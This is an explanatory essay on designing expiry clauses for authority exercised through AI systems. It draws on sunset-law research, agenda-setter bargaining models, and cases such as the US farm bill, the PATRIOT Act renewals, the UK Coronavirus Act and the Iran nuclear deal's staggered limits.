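# Designing the expiry of AI authority: wind-down periods, fallback modes, separate sunsets and automatic continuation

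## Why expiring authority tends to be renewed

A sunset is a date on which a mandate lapses unless someone renews it. A mandate is a grant of authority to decide or act in a stated field, such as a licensing board's power to decide who may practise dentistry.

The Knee Regulatory Research Center's introduction *There Goes the Sun* (2026) describes two main types of sunset. A specific sunset provision gives one statute, or part of one, an end date. A general sunset law puts a state's agencies or programmes on a schedule of reviews and ends each one that the legislature does not reauthorise. Under a looser arrangement, the "soft" sunset, officials must review a rule by a certain date, but the rule stays in force if they do nothing. In *Mut zum Gesetz auf Zeit*, a study for a German foundation of family businesses, Hoffmann and Kullas (2026) argue that a "hard" sunset, under which the rule expires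 unless renewed, puts more pressure on officials to carry out the review and act on its results.

### From Jefferson to Colorado

*Regulatory Exit*, a 2015 law review article by Ruhl and Salzman on how governments leave a field they have entered, quotes a 1789 letter in which Thomas Jefferson told James Madison that every law naturally expires after nineteen years. Jefferson argued that a later generation's power to repeal laws it disliked was not enough. Factions, bribes and unequal representation make it hard for a majority to assemble and repeal a law, whereas a law can expire without a majority.

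Colorado passed the first modern sunset law in 1976. In the 1994 article *Termination, Innovation and the American States*, Daniels counts 36 states with such laws by 1981, 19 of which had adopted them in 1977 alone. Most followed a model bill from Common Cause, a citizens' lobby. Review cycles ran from four to twelve years.

According to Daniels, the main purpose of the Colorado design was to make legislators evaluate the agencies they had set up, not to close them. A sunset shifts the burden of building a majority from critics who want to abolish an agency to supporters who want to keep it. In Texas, for example, each agency first writes a self-evaluation, and the staff of a Sunset Advisory Commission then make their own analysis. The commission holds public hearings and recommends that the legislature keep, change or abolish the agency. If the legislature does not act, the agency ends.

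Baugus and Bose (2015), in *Sunset Legislation in the States*, give the most developed account of why a legislature would want sunset clauses. They began with the suspicion that sunset reviews exist so that politicians can extract donations and favours from frightened professions, but found only weak evidence for it. They argue instead that an agency drifts toward the executive's preferences because the executive runs it. The legislature can threaten the agency's budget, but the agency usually sits inside a larger department, and nobody believes that the legislature will defund a whole department to discipline one board. A sunset applies to that board alone and ends it by default unless it is renewed by a set date.

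If they are right, a sunset can be effective even if it ends very little. A board that fears abolition will accept public members or looser licensing rules without being closed. But this works only if the legislature could let the board's authority lapse and others believe it might.

### How often sunsets end anything

Sunset laws ended the most agencies in their early years. Daniels reports that 271 state boards and agencies had been terminated within six years of the first law. By January 1989 the total was about 325. The two figures come from different surveys and may not match exactly, but the slowdown is steep. Terminations also didn't necessarily shrink government. Florida terminated 90 agencies under its law from 1978 and created 104 new ones. By 1990, twelve states had repealed or suspended their laws, and most of these states had legislatures with little capacity for this kind of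 evaluation. Baugus and Bose estimate that a single review can take several hundred to several thousand hours.

For more recent years, Baugus and Bose collected 505 reviews from eleven states, nearly all from between 2005 and 2014, of which 104 (21 percent) ended in termination. Ohio accounts for 79 of the 104 because it reviews many small boards and ad hoc committees. Without Ohio, the share is about 11 percent. Four states had no terminations. The percentages are rough because the reviews are a convenience sample rather than a random one.

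Texas has the longest continuous record. The Sunset Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* lists 603 reviews since 1977, with 42 agencies and programmes abolished outright (7 percent) and another 54 abolished with their work transferred or merged elsewhere. The second group is more interesting for a drafter because the work continued after the abolition. In 2025 the legislature declined to pass the Texas Lottery Commission's renewal bill, which ended the agency, but passed a separate bill moving the lottery and charitable bingo to the state's licensing department.

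German reviewers reach similar conclusions with fewer numbers. Several German states, including Hesse, Thuringia and North Rhine-Westphalia, have imposed a general duty to put end dates on new administrative rules. Freytag and Schuhmann (2022), in *Bürokratieabbau durch Sunset-Legislation*, surveyed experience in Germany and abroad and found that end dates seldom led to abolition and that rules mostly continued, sometimes with amendments. They advocate sunsets, which makes the finding more persuasive. An earlier review, Wegrich, Shergold and colleagues (2005), in *Effectiveness of sunset legislation and review clauses*, covered Germany and nine other countries and also found only limited effects on the regulatory burden.

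The best recent case for sunsets comes from Hoffmann and Kullas, who looked at Idaho, Virginia, South Korea and Australia and judged that sunsets had helped to cut regulation in all four. Idaho's administrative code shrank from 8,553 pages to 5,318 after 2019. It is hard to say how much of that reduction the sunset caused, because Idaho also set agencies annual targets for cutting text and the governor made the programme a priority. Hoffmann and Kullas also point out that page counts do not measure the cost of compliance.

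The Archbridge Institute makes a much larger claim in its summary of a 2025 study by Tanner Jones and Ryan Quandt, which associates sunset laws with a rise of about 27 percent in a state's output per head within ten years. That seems far too large to take at face value, and the Institute acknowledges that the effect is meaningfully smaller when poorly matched states are excluded from the comparison. The Institute more plausibly explains the timing by saying that early reviews clear out a backlog of low-value agencies, and the surviving agencies then learn how to get through a review.

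A low rate of termination does not by itself show that sunsets fail. Some mandates deserve renewal, and Baugus and Bose would add that the threat of termination has already had its effect by the time of the vote. But the record looks the same whether a legislature renewed a mandate because it had proved its worth or because legislators could not face letting it expire.

### How dependence turns a deadline into a threat

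When a mandate is new, the older way of doing the job usually still exists, and going back to it would be easy. Over time, users plan around the new function, the staff who knew the old procedure retire or move to other work, and competing suppliers leave for lack of customers. Each of these decisions is reasonable for the person making it, but together they raise the cost of letting the mandate expire on its sunset date. Freytag and Schuhmann use a term from earlier work, "termination costs", for the administrative cost of ending a rule plus the cost to everyone of adapting to its absence.

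Ruhl and Salzman give the example of grazing on federal land in the American West, where ranchers hold allotments that have fixed terms on paper but have become so entrenched that they are in effect perpetual. They recommend that governments plan their exit when they enter a policy area. Ruhl and Salzman are just as worried about governments leaving too soon, as when officials take a bird off the endangered list before it has recovered.

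Dependence on an authority also gives it defenders. Wegrich and colleagues accept that a sunset formally shifts the burden of proof onto an authority's supporters, but they think its main practical effect is to mobilize them. The agency, the ministry behind it and the interest groups around it all have an interest in keeping the authority, and they know the subject better than anyone else. Officials who want less regulation in general have no comparable allies when the expiry date arrives.

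Hesse's routine legislation illustrates this tendency. Seventeen of the state's laws were due to expire at the end of 2025. In June, the Hessische Landesregierung (the state government) proposed extending ten of them in a single bill, the *Gesetz zur Verlängerung der Geltungsdauer und Änderung befristeter Rechtsvorschriften* (2025). The bill lists no alternatives ("Keine") and notes that the laws would go out of force without an extension. Six more laws were to be extended in separate bills, and the government let one lapse because changes in federal law had already made it obsolete. The parliament's legal affairs committee considered the ten-law bill the day it arrived and recommended it unchanged, according to the Hessischer Landtag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht* (2025). An earlier bill from the Hessische Landesregierung (2023) had extended seven other expiring laws in nearly the same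 words.

Hesse's ministries did evaluate these laws, and the bill gives their reasons for renewal. One of the ten requires people in certain disputes, such as quarrels between neighbours, to try conciliation before they can sue. As evidence that the procedure had become established, the bill cites the conciliation office of the Frankfurt bar, which closed 229 cases in 2023, of which 198 failed and 19 ended in a settlement. The bill also says that the law provides work for lawyers and mediators. The ministry had consulted two bar associations, the association of lay conciliators, a senior judge and the municipalities. The bill reports support for renewal and extends the law by ten years. There may well be good reasons for that, since conciliation is cheap and can keep small claims out of court. But if supporters had really had to prove their case, a success rate of about 8 percent at the one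 office cited would have been awkward for them.

The pressure to renew is stronger where a lapse would stop an entire function at once, which is known as a cliff edge. The holder of the mandate can then argue for renewal by describing the disruption a lapse would cause, without having to show that the mandate has worked well. Critics who wanted changes must either vote for the renewal on offer or take the blame for the disruption. The sunset had moved the burden of proof onto supporters, but the cliff edge moves it back to critics. Legislators can also add other measures to a bill that has to pass. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, which campaigns for smaller government, complains that special interests have used the state's "must pass" sunset bills to enlarge government, and wants the provision repealed.

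Authority sometimes lapses despite resistance. Florida ended its Public Service Commission's power to regulate trucking in 1980 despite vigorous lobbying by the truckers' own association, according to a report in the Alaska Legislature's *HLAB Sunset Legislation* file. Texas let its dental board expire after the board failed to reach a compromise that the legislature wanted. In Idaho the whole administrative code lapsed in 2019, when a quarrelling legislature failed for the first time to pass the annual bill that renewed it, and the governor used the lapse to rewrite the rules. These cases are few and differ a good deal, but a mandate seems easier to end when its function can continue without it. In Florida trucks could run without the commission, and in Idaho someone was ready to write new rules, much as a second department was ready to run the Texas lottery.

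### What AI authority means

AI authority is a mandate that someone exercises through an AI system, or that the system itself holds. These systems range from those that advise an official to those that make decisions and carry them out.

Hoffmann and Kullas describe an AI review of Virginia's regulations that the then governor ordered in July 2025. Since 2026 the state's agencies have had to use AI in their periodic reviews to find requirements that duplicate each other or conflict with state or federal law, to compare them with those of neighbouring states, and to look for shorter wording. The AI's role is advisory, and the agencies decide what to change. If the order lapsed, their staff would have to read the rules themselves, which would be slow but possible.

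A benefits agency might authorise an AI system to approve or refuse claims and release the payments, with no official reviewing ordinary cases. In the first months, the caseworkers are still there, so if the authority lapsed, the agency would return to the previous year's procedure. Five years later, the agency may have moved most of them to other jobs, and claimants will expect an answer within the hour. A lapse would then mean that people do not get paid. No legislature will want to allow that, and the system's supplier will know this when it negotiates the renewal.

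The two differ only in degree. An agency that uses AI for long enough to review its rules may also lose the people who could review them without it.

Freytag and Schuhmann think sunsets are especially useful where technology changes quickly, because rules there go out of date fast. That is a fair argument for putting end dates on AI mandates, but an end date does not help much if nobody dares to let the mandate lapse when the date arrives.

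### Four ways to soften the stop

A drafter can try to make the stop less abrupt with a wind-down period, a fixed time after the authority lapses in which the holder finishes or hands over existing work and starts no new work. This protects people whose cases are still open, provided that nobody can keep extending it.

A fallback mode is a reduced service, specified in advance, that runs after the full mandate ends. In the benefits example, the agency might keep paying existing claimants at their current rate while a small human team handles urgent new claims.

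Separate sunsets give powers that were granted together different end dates or separate renewal votes. The legislature could then withdraw the system's power to refuse claims while keeping its power to approve them.

Automatic continuation is a rule that keeps a mandate or its funding going when no one decides whether to renew it. This prevents an abrupt lapse, but may also remove the reason to make that decision.

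Wind-down periods, fallback modes, separate sunsets and automatic continuation all make a lapse easier to survive. Any of them can go too far, because supporters who lose nothing by a lapse have no reason to argue their case again. Each design needs to keep the possibility of a lapse credible, which requires that the deciding body can tolerate what happens if the authority expires and that the mandate's supporters would still lose something.

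## Choosing what happens if nobody renews

If a sunset clause gives only an end date, the function stops on that date. Stopping is one possible default, meaning what happens if nobody acts by the sunset. A drafter could instead provide for a reduced service, hand the work to another body, let an older law take effect again, or allow the mandate to continue. The choice matters even if the legislature always renews the mandate, because everyone negotiating the renewal knows what will happen if they fail to agree.

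### One offer, yes or no

The standard account of this bargaining comes from Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*. They had in mind local referendums, such as an American school district's vote on its budget. The law sets a fall-back amount that the district may spend if the voters say no. One official or board, the "agenda setter", proposes a budget, and nobody else can propose an alternative. Each voter votes for the proposal if it is at least as good for them as the fall-back. The setter knows what the voters want and would like the largest possible budget, so the setter proposes the highest figure that half of them will still accept. Romer and Rosenthal do not assume bad faith, since the setter may be a school superintendent who sincerely believes that the community needs more schooling.

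Suppose the deciding voter would ideally spend $10 million, and dislikes spending a million too much as much as spending a million too little. If the fall-back after a "no" vote is no money at all, this voter will accept any budget up to $20 million. If the fall-back is $6 million, the voter will accept up to $14 million, and if it is $10 million, the voter gets the ideal budget. If it is $12 million, no larger budget would pass, so the setter leaves the $12 million in place. A low fall-back therefore produces a high budget, and a high fall-back lets the setter keep what it already has. Romer and Rosenthal's *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (1979) calls the fall-back the "reversion point", a term still in use.

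Their other example is a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge. In the model, the worse the old bridge is, the more expensive a replacement the voters will approve, whereas ordinary cost-benefit analysis suggests that the right size for the new bridge does not depend on the state of the old one. If the old bridge is bad enough, the voters approve a replacement so expensive that every voter would have preferred a cheaper one.

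Romer and Rosenthal applied the argument to sunset laws when such laws were new. A 1976 bill in Congress would have required federal programmes to seek new budget authority at least every five years. Romer and Rosenthal warned that if a majority would never let an activity's budget fall to zero, the threat of zero would help the agency, and that a reversion level above zero would control spending better. They presented this as speculation beyond their formal results. It also assumes that the agency controls the proposal and that overworked committees do not examine it closely.

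### The same bargain over a mandate

Suppose the benefits agency uses an AI system to decide claims, and the legislature values the system's present mandate at 100. The system's supplier and the officials who rely on it draft the renewal. They would like a longer term, a higher fee and fewer inspections.

If the default is a cliff edge, payments stop when the mandate expires, an outcome the legislature values at −300. It will accept any renewal worth more than that. The supporters could therefore offer terms worth −250, and the legislature would do better to accept them even though the mandate would do more harm than good.

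Now suppose that a lapse leads to a reduced service worth 60, which covers only existing claimants and urgent new cases. The legislature can refuse anything worth less than 60, so the supporters may still push it down from 100, but only as far as 60.

If the present mandate continues by default, the legislature cannot end up with less than the 100 that the mandate is worth to it. But the mandate's supporters no longer need the legislature's agreement to keep it. Suppose the legislature wants a cheaper contract and a right of appeal, a reform worth 130 to it. If the supporters can block a bill, perhaps through a friendly committee chair, they will block this one and keep the present mandate.

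We also need to assign values to the supporters' outcomes to work out when they would give way. Suppose the present mandate is worth 100 to them and the reform 70. The reduced service is worth 20, because other people run most of it, and the cliff edge is worth nothing.

| Default | Worth to the legislature | Most it can lose in a renewal | Worth to the supporters | Their response to the reform |
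|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff edge | −300 | 400 | 0 | Refuse, because they do not believe the legislature would allow a lapse |
| Reduced service | 60 | 40 | 20 | Accept 70 rather than risk 20 |
| Present mandate continues | 100 | 0 | 100 | Refuse, because they keep 100 |

The two-part test follows from these numbers. A default keeps lapse credible if the deciding body can bear a lapse and the mandate's supporters would still lose by it. The body's loss from a lapse (100 minus the value of the default) is the most that supporters can extract from the body, and the supporters' own loss is the most they will concede to avoid a lapse. A drafter therefore wants the body's loss to be small and the supporters' loss to be large. With the reduced service, the body loses 40 and the supporters lose 80. Under automatic continuation, neither loses anything. Under the cliff edge, the supporters would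 lose 100, but this gives them little reason to concede because nobody expects a lapse to happen.

If the present holder also runs the reduced service, it is hard to make that service good for its users but unattractive to the holder, since any improvement is likely to benefit the holder too. The Texas lottery did not have this problem because another department took it over.

In the simple model nothing lapses, because a setter who knows exactly what the voters will accept always offers it or is content with the fall-back. A reviewer can therefore learn little about whether the default is sound from a long run of renewals, and more from the terms of those renewals. Actual lapses, like those of the Texas dental board and Idaho's administrative code, come from failed compromises and quarrels that the model leaves out.

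### Where the test is weak

Rosenthal (2012) himself wrote in *The Setter Model* that the model "puts enormous, restrictive structure on the political process". The most important restriction here is that the proposer makes only one offer. In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) let the proposer make a series of proposals, each fitted to whatever the previous vote put in place. Even though voters look ahead and the proposer cannot make binding promises about later proposals, she gets her favourite outcome whatever the initial default. This result requires a condition on preferences that holds in many settings, including disputes over how to divide money.

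If a legislature works that way, a well-chosen default will not protect it from supporters who control the agenda and can keep proposing renewal. Other members would also need the right to put an amendment or a rival renewal to a vote. Romer and Rosenthal likewise thought that groups who want less spending had much to gain from weakening the agenda setter's monopoly, though they expected such coalitions to be hard to form.

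The test also assumes a single decision-maker. If two chambers must both approve a renewal, one may value the reduced service at 60 and the other at −300. The renewal must then be worth at least 60 to the first chamber, while the second will accept almost anything, including demands from the first that have nothing to do with the mandate. Because the chamber that minds a lapse least has the most bargaining power, a drafter has to apply the test to each body with a veto. Even within one electorate, the default can change which voter is decisive. In the bridge example, the decisive voter among the three changes several times as the old bridge gets better.

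A third weakness is that the test can overlook harm to people who have no vote. A legislature may find a suspended benefit bearable when the claimants do not, because their loss affects its decision only if it reaches legislators as complaints, bad publicity or lost seats. A drafter could therefore pass the test with a default that is cruel to people without influence, since the test covers only whether a lapse is credible, not whether it is decent.

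### When this year's decision becomes next year's default

Romer and Rosenthal studied a single vote, but mandates come up for renewal repeatedly, and what the parties agree this time often becomes the default next time. More than 60 percent of US government spending works this way, according to *Bargaining over Mandatory Spending and Entitlements* (Azzimonti, Mihalache and Karpuska, 2020). Programmes such as Medicare continue until Congress changes them, while other spending needs a new appropriation each year. Automatic continuing resolutions, which carry an old budget forward when Congress has not passed a new one, would extend the practice to that spending too.

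Dziuda and Loeper (2016), in *Dynamic collective choice with endogenous status quo*, explain how automatic continuation can go wrong. In the basic version of their model, two parties repeatedly choose between two policies as conditions and preferences change. The existing policy carries over to the next period unless both parties want to switch. Each party therefore considers how its vote will affect its future bargaining position. Fiscal conservatives may oppose extra spending in a recession even when they think the economy needs it, because their opponents could later veto a return to normal spending.

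This behaviour reinforces itself. The more disagreement each side expects, the more it values having its preferred default in place, so both sides become more stubborn and disagree more. In a numerical example from Dziuda and Loeper (2011), an earlier version of the article, the parties' real preferences differ 34 percent of the time but their votes differ 77 percent of the time. If the parties are patient and far enough apart, they stop agreeing on anything. Adding veto holders makes the distortion worse. It disappears under simple majority rule, where the same member is always decisive.

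Another of Dziuda and Loeper's examples shows that making a mandate hard to revive can keep it in force. In the terms used here, three members vote on whether a mandate is in force, and under majority rule it is in force 69 percent of the time. A reform then requires unanimity to restore a mandate that has ended, but still lets a majority end one. If members voted only on the mandate's current merits, the figure would fall to 55 percent. Instead it rises above 99.9 percent, because a member who would otherwise end the mandate for now fears never getting it back. The exact figures depend on the preferences they chose, but the reasoning applies generally, because members are more willing to allow a lapse that the body can reverse.

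Their remedy is a default that stays the same whatever the parties last agreed, and they count automatic sunsets as an example. This argument for sunsets differs from the usual one, which is that they force reviews. But where conditions alternate, as between boom and recession, a fixed default may suit some periods badly, and the best default may have to vary with conditions.

Bowen, Chen and Eraslan (2014), in *Mandatory versus Discretionary Spending*, view defaults that carry over more favourably. In their model, two parties divide a fixed budget between a public good and payments to their own side. The parties provide more of the public good if spending on it continues until someone changes it than if the spending lapses every period, and under some conditions both expect to be better off. The continuing programme reduces the damage when power changes hands.

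The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Bowen and colleagues assumed a stable environment and Dziuda and Loeper a changing one. *Efficiency of Flexible Budgetary Institutions* (Bowen, Chen and colleagues, 2016) models turnover in power and a changing environment together. If all spending lapses each period, its level depends on who is in power. If it all continues, the level either still depends on who is in power or gets stuck. Letting some spending lapse and some continue can do better than either. When the need for a service is falling, for instance, the party in power can set the continuing part at the level that will suit the next period and add one-off money for the present. Over a longer horizon this simple mixture is no longer enough, but sunsets with well-chosen dates can work, as can formulas tied to conditions, like the American rule that extends unemployment benefits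 when unemployment is high.

The effect of a default also depends on the kind of spending it continues. In the model of Azzimonti and colleagues, both parties are better off when spending on public goods, which everyone uses, continues by default than when they decide it each year, although they end up providing too much. When entitlements, which go to particular groups, continue by default, each party is tempted to overpay its own supporters now to bargain from a stronger position later. If one party tends to stay in power for long, the result can be worse than if nothing continued by default.

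These papers all present mathematical models without testing them on actual expiring mandates. Still, the models suggest that a drafter should fix the default in the founding law, separately from the terms of each renewal, so that a concession made in one round does not become the minimum for the next. If part of a mandate must continue, continuing the service that the public uses seems safer than continuing the holder's fee or exclusive rights.

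### The farm bill's "permanent law"

Some people think a default that nobody would accept can be useful. The best-known example is the American farm bill, the law on farm support and food aid that Congress rewrites about every five years. Older price-support provisions, from 1938 and 1949, have no end date. Each farm bill since the 1960s has suspended them for a few years without repealing them, so they take effect again if Congress lets the suspension run out. The Congressional Research Service's *Expiration of the 2018 Farm Bill and Extension for 2025* (2024) notes that some people regard this "permanent law" as an assurance that Congress will return to farm policy on time. Members of Congress have proposed repealing or replacing it for three decades without success.

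The old provisions tie support to "parity", the relation between farmers' prices and their costs in 1910–1914, and don't adjust for a century of rising productivity. The Department of Agriculture would have to buy dairy products until the price of milk rose to the required level. In 2024 that level was $49.43 per hundred pounds, while the market price was $22.80. The price of milk in shops might more than double. The Congressional Research Service's *The Farm Bill After FY2025 Budget Reconciliation* (2025) puts the cost of supporting dairy this way at about $17 billion a year, compared with projected spending of $10 million under the existing programme.

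This arrangement fails the first part of the two-part test by design, and it may also fail the second. Soybean, peanut and sugar growers would lose from a lapse because the old laws give them no support. But dairy farmers might receive more money, at least until the disruption damaged their market.

The threat does make Congress act, but it often does little. It extended the 2018 farm bill for a year at a time in 2023, 2024 and 2025. In 2008 it extended parts of an earlier one six times, sometimes for only a week. The setter model would predict harsher terms than these. The terms are probably milder because no single group controls the offer, since a plain extension is always available as an alternative to any new bill. Expiry is also less abrupt than it looks, because the department might need time to write new rules and the market effects could take weeks or months to appear. At the end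 of 2013 Congress let an extension run out because a new bill was close.

In July 2025 Congress renewed most of the modern crop and dairy programmes through 2031. It used budget reconciliation, which avoids the usual 60-vote hurdle in the Senate but admits only measures that affect the budget. Official estimates had never found that extending the suspension of the old price supports would do so, so the law left the extension out. The old supports are therefore due to return on 1 January 2027, beginning with milk, even though their replacements run for several more years.

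A new farm bill would be the usual way to prevent this. The Senate Agriculture Committee voted one down in August 2026 in a party split over food stamp costs, according to Roll Call's *Farm bill rejected in partisan split over food stamp cost-sharing* (2026). By mid-September the committee had passed the Agricultural Act of 2026 by 12 votes to 11, but the full Senate had yet to vote on it, as Zaks (2026) reported in *After Tense Markup, Farm Bill's True Test Awaits on the Senate Floor*. Legislators were therefore arguing about food stamps under a deadline that concerned the price of milk. An unbearable default puts pressure on the whole bill, including provisions unrelated to that default.

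### Questions to settle before drafting

A drafter who can answer the following questions will know most of what the expiry clauses need to do.

- What exactly happens on the day after the sunset if nobody acts, and who has to carry it out? The answer should cover older laws that would come back into force.
- How much worse is that for the deciding body than the present mandate? If it would accept a plainly bad renewal to avoid the default, the default needs work before anything else does.
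- What would each of the mandate's supporters lose? Some of them may do better out of a lapse, as dairy farmers might.
- Who writes the renewal proposal, and can anyone else get an amendment or a rival version to a vote?
- Which bodies can refuse a renewal, and which can block a reform? The two-part test has to hold for each of them.
- Who would suffer from a lapse without having a vote, and what protects them?
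- Does whatever the parties agree this time become the default next time? If it does, they will bargain over both at once.
- How hard would it be to restore the mandate after a lapse? The harder it is, the less willing anyone will be to let it end.
- When will these answers go out of date? A reduced service worth 60 in the first year may be worth far less in the fifth, once the people who could run it have left.

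## Giving separate powers separate expiry dates

Most mandates contain several powers, and a body that wants to end one of them often has to vote on all of them at once. Suppose a city council has authorised an AI system to plan road repairs and to pay contractors without an official's signature. The council values the planning at 100 and the unsigned payments at −40, because of errors and fraud. If it can only vote on the whole mandate, renewal is worth 60 and a lapse is worth 0, so it renews a power it would rather end. Voting on each power separately would let it keep the planning and end the unsigned payments.

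The gain disappears if the powers depend on each other. If repairs would wait for months without the automatic payments, the planning alone might be worth only 30, and the council would do better to keep both powers. A drafter therefore has to find out about these dependencies before choosing dates.

### Splitting the mandate

Setting separate expiry dates starts with listing everything the holder may do as specific actions. "Runs the repair programme" covers several powers, so it should be split into entries such as "reads inspection reports" and "pays invoices up to $50,000". The list should also include the safeguards that come with the powers, such as audits and rights of appeal, because an end date can remove those too.

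To find out which powers depend on others, the drafter supposes that each power alone has lapsed and works through an ordinary case. The dependence is often one-way. For example, a system can recommend a repair without being able to pay for it, but it cannot recommend anything without reading the inspection reports. Powers that are useless without each other should expire on the same date. The drafter also checks whether another law or contract grants the same power, because a lapse would then change very little.

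The next step is to rank the powers separately by how much harm they could do and how hard they would be to replace. A dangerous power that is easy to replace should have the earliest date, because the deciding body can manage without it. A dangerous power that is hard to replace also needs an early date, but someone has to arrange the replacement first or nobody will dare to let the power lapse. Harmless powers can have long terms. Safeguards should last at least as long as the powers they restrain, and often longer, since complaints and audits tend to come afterwards.

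### Choosing dates and votes

If the powers share one expiry date but get separate votes, the deciding body reviews the whole mandate once and can see how its parts interact. However, all the powers still lapse at once if the body passes nothing, and supporters have a strong incentive to merge the votes.

Staggered dates prevent all the powers from lapsing at once, and the body can learn from one lapse before it decides on the next power. But they require more reviews, each of which takes a lot of staff time. A minor deadline may also pass without anyone but the holder noticing.

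Setting an early expiry date for only the most dangerous power takes less effort. It also forces a decision before users and staff depend on that power. The drawback is that the decision will rest on little evidence, because a rare but serious failure may not show up in the first year.

For most mandates, it is sensible to give the most dangerous power an early expiry date and the others a later shared date, with a separate vote on each. Giving every power a different date seems worth the trouble only where losing them all on one day would be unbearable.

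### The PATRIOT Act, 2001 to 2020

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress widened the government's surveillance powers in the USA PATRIOT Act. Many of the changes amended the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), the 1978 law under which a special court approves surveillance for foreign intelligence. The Congressional Research Service's *USA PATRIOT Act Sunset* lists, for one part of the Act, sixteen provisions due to expire at the end of 2005 and eleven with no end date. The more dangerous provisions were not always the temporary ones. Warrants for searches that the target learns about only later were permanent, while the temporary provisions included the rules on liability and discipline for privacy violations.

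In 2004 Congress added a "lone wolf" provision with the same end date. It allowed surveillance of a foreigner engaged in international terrorism even without evidence linking them to a foreign government or group.

By July 2005 both chambers had voted to make fourteen of the sixteen provisions permanent. They disagreed about how long the others should last, with the Senate choosing four years and the House ten. According to the Congressional Research Service's *USA PATRIOT Improvement and Reauthorization Act of 2005*, several senators thought that the compromise text did too little for civil liberties, and the Senate blocked it in December. Congress postponed the sunset twice, by about five weeks each time, and passed the renewal in March 2006. Three powers kept an end date, now 31 December 2009:

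- roving wiretaps, which follow a target who changes phones (section 206)
- court orders for business records and other "tangible things" (section 215)
- the lone wolf provision.

The renewal also put new limits on section 215. The FBI had to state facts showing why the records were relevant, and one of three senior officials had to approve any request for sensitive records such as library or medical files. The Justice Department's inspector general had to audit past use of the power. The senators who held out won three more safeguards, including a procedure to challenge the secrecy order that came with each request.

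Their delay worked partly because the same bill contained fourteen provisions that both chambers wanted. A shared expiry date can give leverage to critics as well as supporters, and the critics lost it once the fourteen provisions became permanent.

Congress moved the expiry date of the three remaining powers four times between 2009 and 2011, always together and once in a defence spending act (Liu, 2021, *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions*). In 2013 the press revealed that the National Security Agency (NSA) was using section 215 to collect domestic telephone records in bulk. The three powers lapsed on 1 June 2015. A day later Congress restored them in an act that limited section 215 to requests based on a specific identifier, such as one for a person or an account.

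They lapsed again on 15 March 2020. The House had passed a renewal with further limits. The Senate passed a plain 77-day extension instead, but the House left town without voting on it, according to EFF, a digital-rights group. In May the Senate passed an amended version of the House bill, but the two chambers never reconciled their texts.

The government could still use the powers in investigations that had begun before the sunset, because the law had a savings clause, which keeps existing matters valid after the law behind them lapses. For new investigations, the law went back to its wording of 25 October 2001. Under that wording, the FBI could demand records from only four kinds of business, including storage and vehicle rental firms, and it needed specific facts suggesting that the person concerned was a foreign power or its agent.

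Some parts of the law were awkwardly connected. FISA still allowed a court to approve a wiretap without naming the place, but the court could no longer order unnamed companies to help, so Liu thought most new roving wiretaps had probably become impossible. Congress had added a power over telephone records to section 215 in 2015 without giving it a separate end date, so that power lapsed when section 215 did.

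Separating the three powers probably made their lapse easier to accept, since the rest of the Act was no longer at stake. But the powers had also lost much of their value. In 2009 the Justice Department acknowledged that it had never used the lone wolf provision. In 2018 the NSA announced that it was deleting three years of telephone records because of technical irregularities, and newspapers later reported that it might end the programme. The case is good evidence that a legislature will let isolated powers lapse when they matter little to it, but weaker evidence about powers that its agencies use every day.

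### The Coronavirus Act and the single vote

The UK Parliament passed the *Coronavirus Act 2020* after four sitting days of debate. Most of its provisions were due to expire after two years, but ministers could change the expiry date of each provision separately. Section 88 let them suspend and revive a provision repeatedly. Section 90 let them end a provision early or postpone its expiry by up to six months at a time. They needed both Houses' approval before ending a provision early, but they could order a postponement first and seek approval afterwards.

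Ministers used these powers to end 20 temporary provisions early, suspend four and extend five past March 2022, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Two Monthly Report on the status on the non-devolved provisions* (2022). Four of the five extensions kept powers in force until their replacements in new laws took effect. The replacement for the power to hold remote court hearings was permanent.

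Parliament had much less precise control, because MPs voted every six months on whether the temporary provisions as a whole should stay in force. They agreed by 330 votes to 24 in September 2020 and by 484 to 76 in March 2021. *Coronavirus Act renewal* (Fowler, 2021) explains that the Speaker refused to select amendments both times because a partial decision might leave the law unclear and send the matter to the courts. Two days before the Act became law, the MP David Davis had warned that MPs might face eight good measures and one or two bad ones and have to pass them all, "rendering it a rubber stamp" (quoted by CVRO, 2021, a University of Birmingham project on the review of pandemic law).

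Ministers could therefore end the powers one at a time, but the MPs reviewing them could not. Fowler thinks that ministers gave up unneeded provisions partly to persuade MPs to renew the others. That is a benefit, though ministers still chose what to give up. A drafter could address the Speaker's worry by stating in the original law what happens if members reject any one item.

The Coronavirus Act also shows why a drafter should look for duplicate powers. Section 88 did not let ministers suspend the Act's powers over infectious people and public gatherings. Yet if those powers had lapsed, ministers could still have imposed another lockdown in England, because they had imposed the earlier ones under the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984. Fowler counted 513 pieces of secondary legislation on the pandemic, of which only 26 were made under the Coronavirus Act.

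### The Iran deal's staggered limits

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six major powers put end dates on restrictions rather than on powers, so Iran would gain more freedom each time one expired. The Iran Primer's *Timing of Key Sunsets in Nuclear Deal* gives dates from 2020 to 2041 for restrictions in the deal and in the UN resolution that endorsed it.

| Due to end | Restriction |
|---|---|
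| October 2020 | UN embargo on conventional arms |
| October 2023 | UN restrictions on ballistic missiles |
| January 2026 | Limit on the number of basic centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium |
| January 2031 | Cap of 3.67 percent on enrichment and of 300 kilograms on the stockpile |
| January 2036 | Monitoring of centrifuge production |
| January 2041 | Monitoring of uranium mines and mills |

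Iran's promise never to seek nuclear weapons had no end date. The limits were to end before much of the monitoring, which makes some sense because the monitoring could have given warning if Iran misused its new freedom.

But the limits also depended on each other, and a restriction can lose much of its value before it expires if an earlier lapse removes something it relied on. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Iran deal timeline* objected that Iran could stockpile centrifuges up to 17 times as efficient as its existing ones by year eight, and could run any number at its Natanz plant by year ten. The cap on enrichment would then have five years left but would offer less protection, because a country with more and faster centrifuges needs less time to turn low-enriched uranium into material for a bomb.

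The parties did not follow the timetable to the end. The United States withdrew from the deal in 2018, and Iran began breaching the limits in 2019. The UN missile restrictions still expired on schedule in October 2023, but the American and European sanctions due to end at about the same time stayed in place. Iran declared the whole deal terminated on 18 October 2025. When one side accepts an obligation in exchange for another's, the text has to set a fixed date for each and also specify what happens to the later dates if someone breaks an earlier promise.

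### Losing safeguards along with powers

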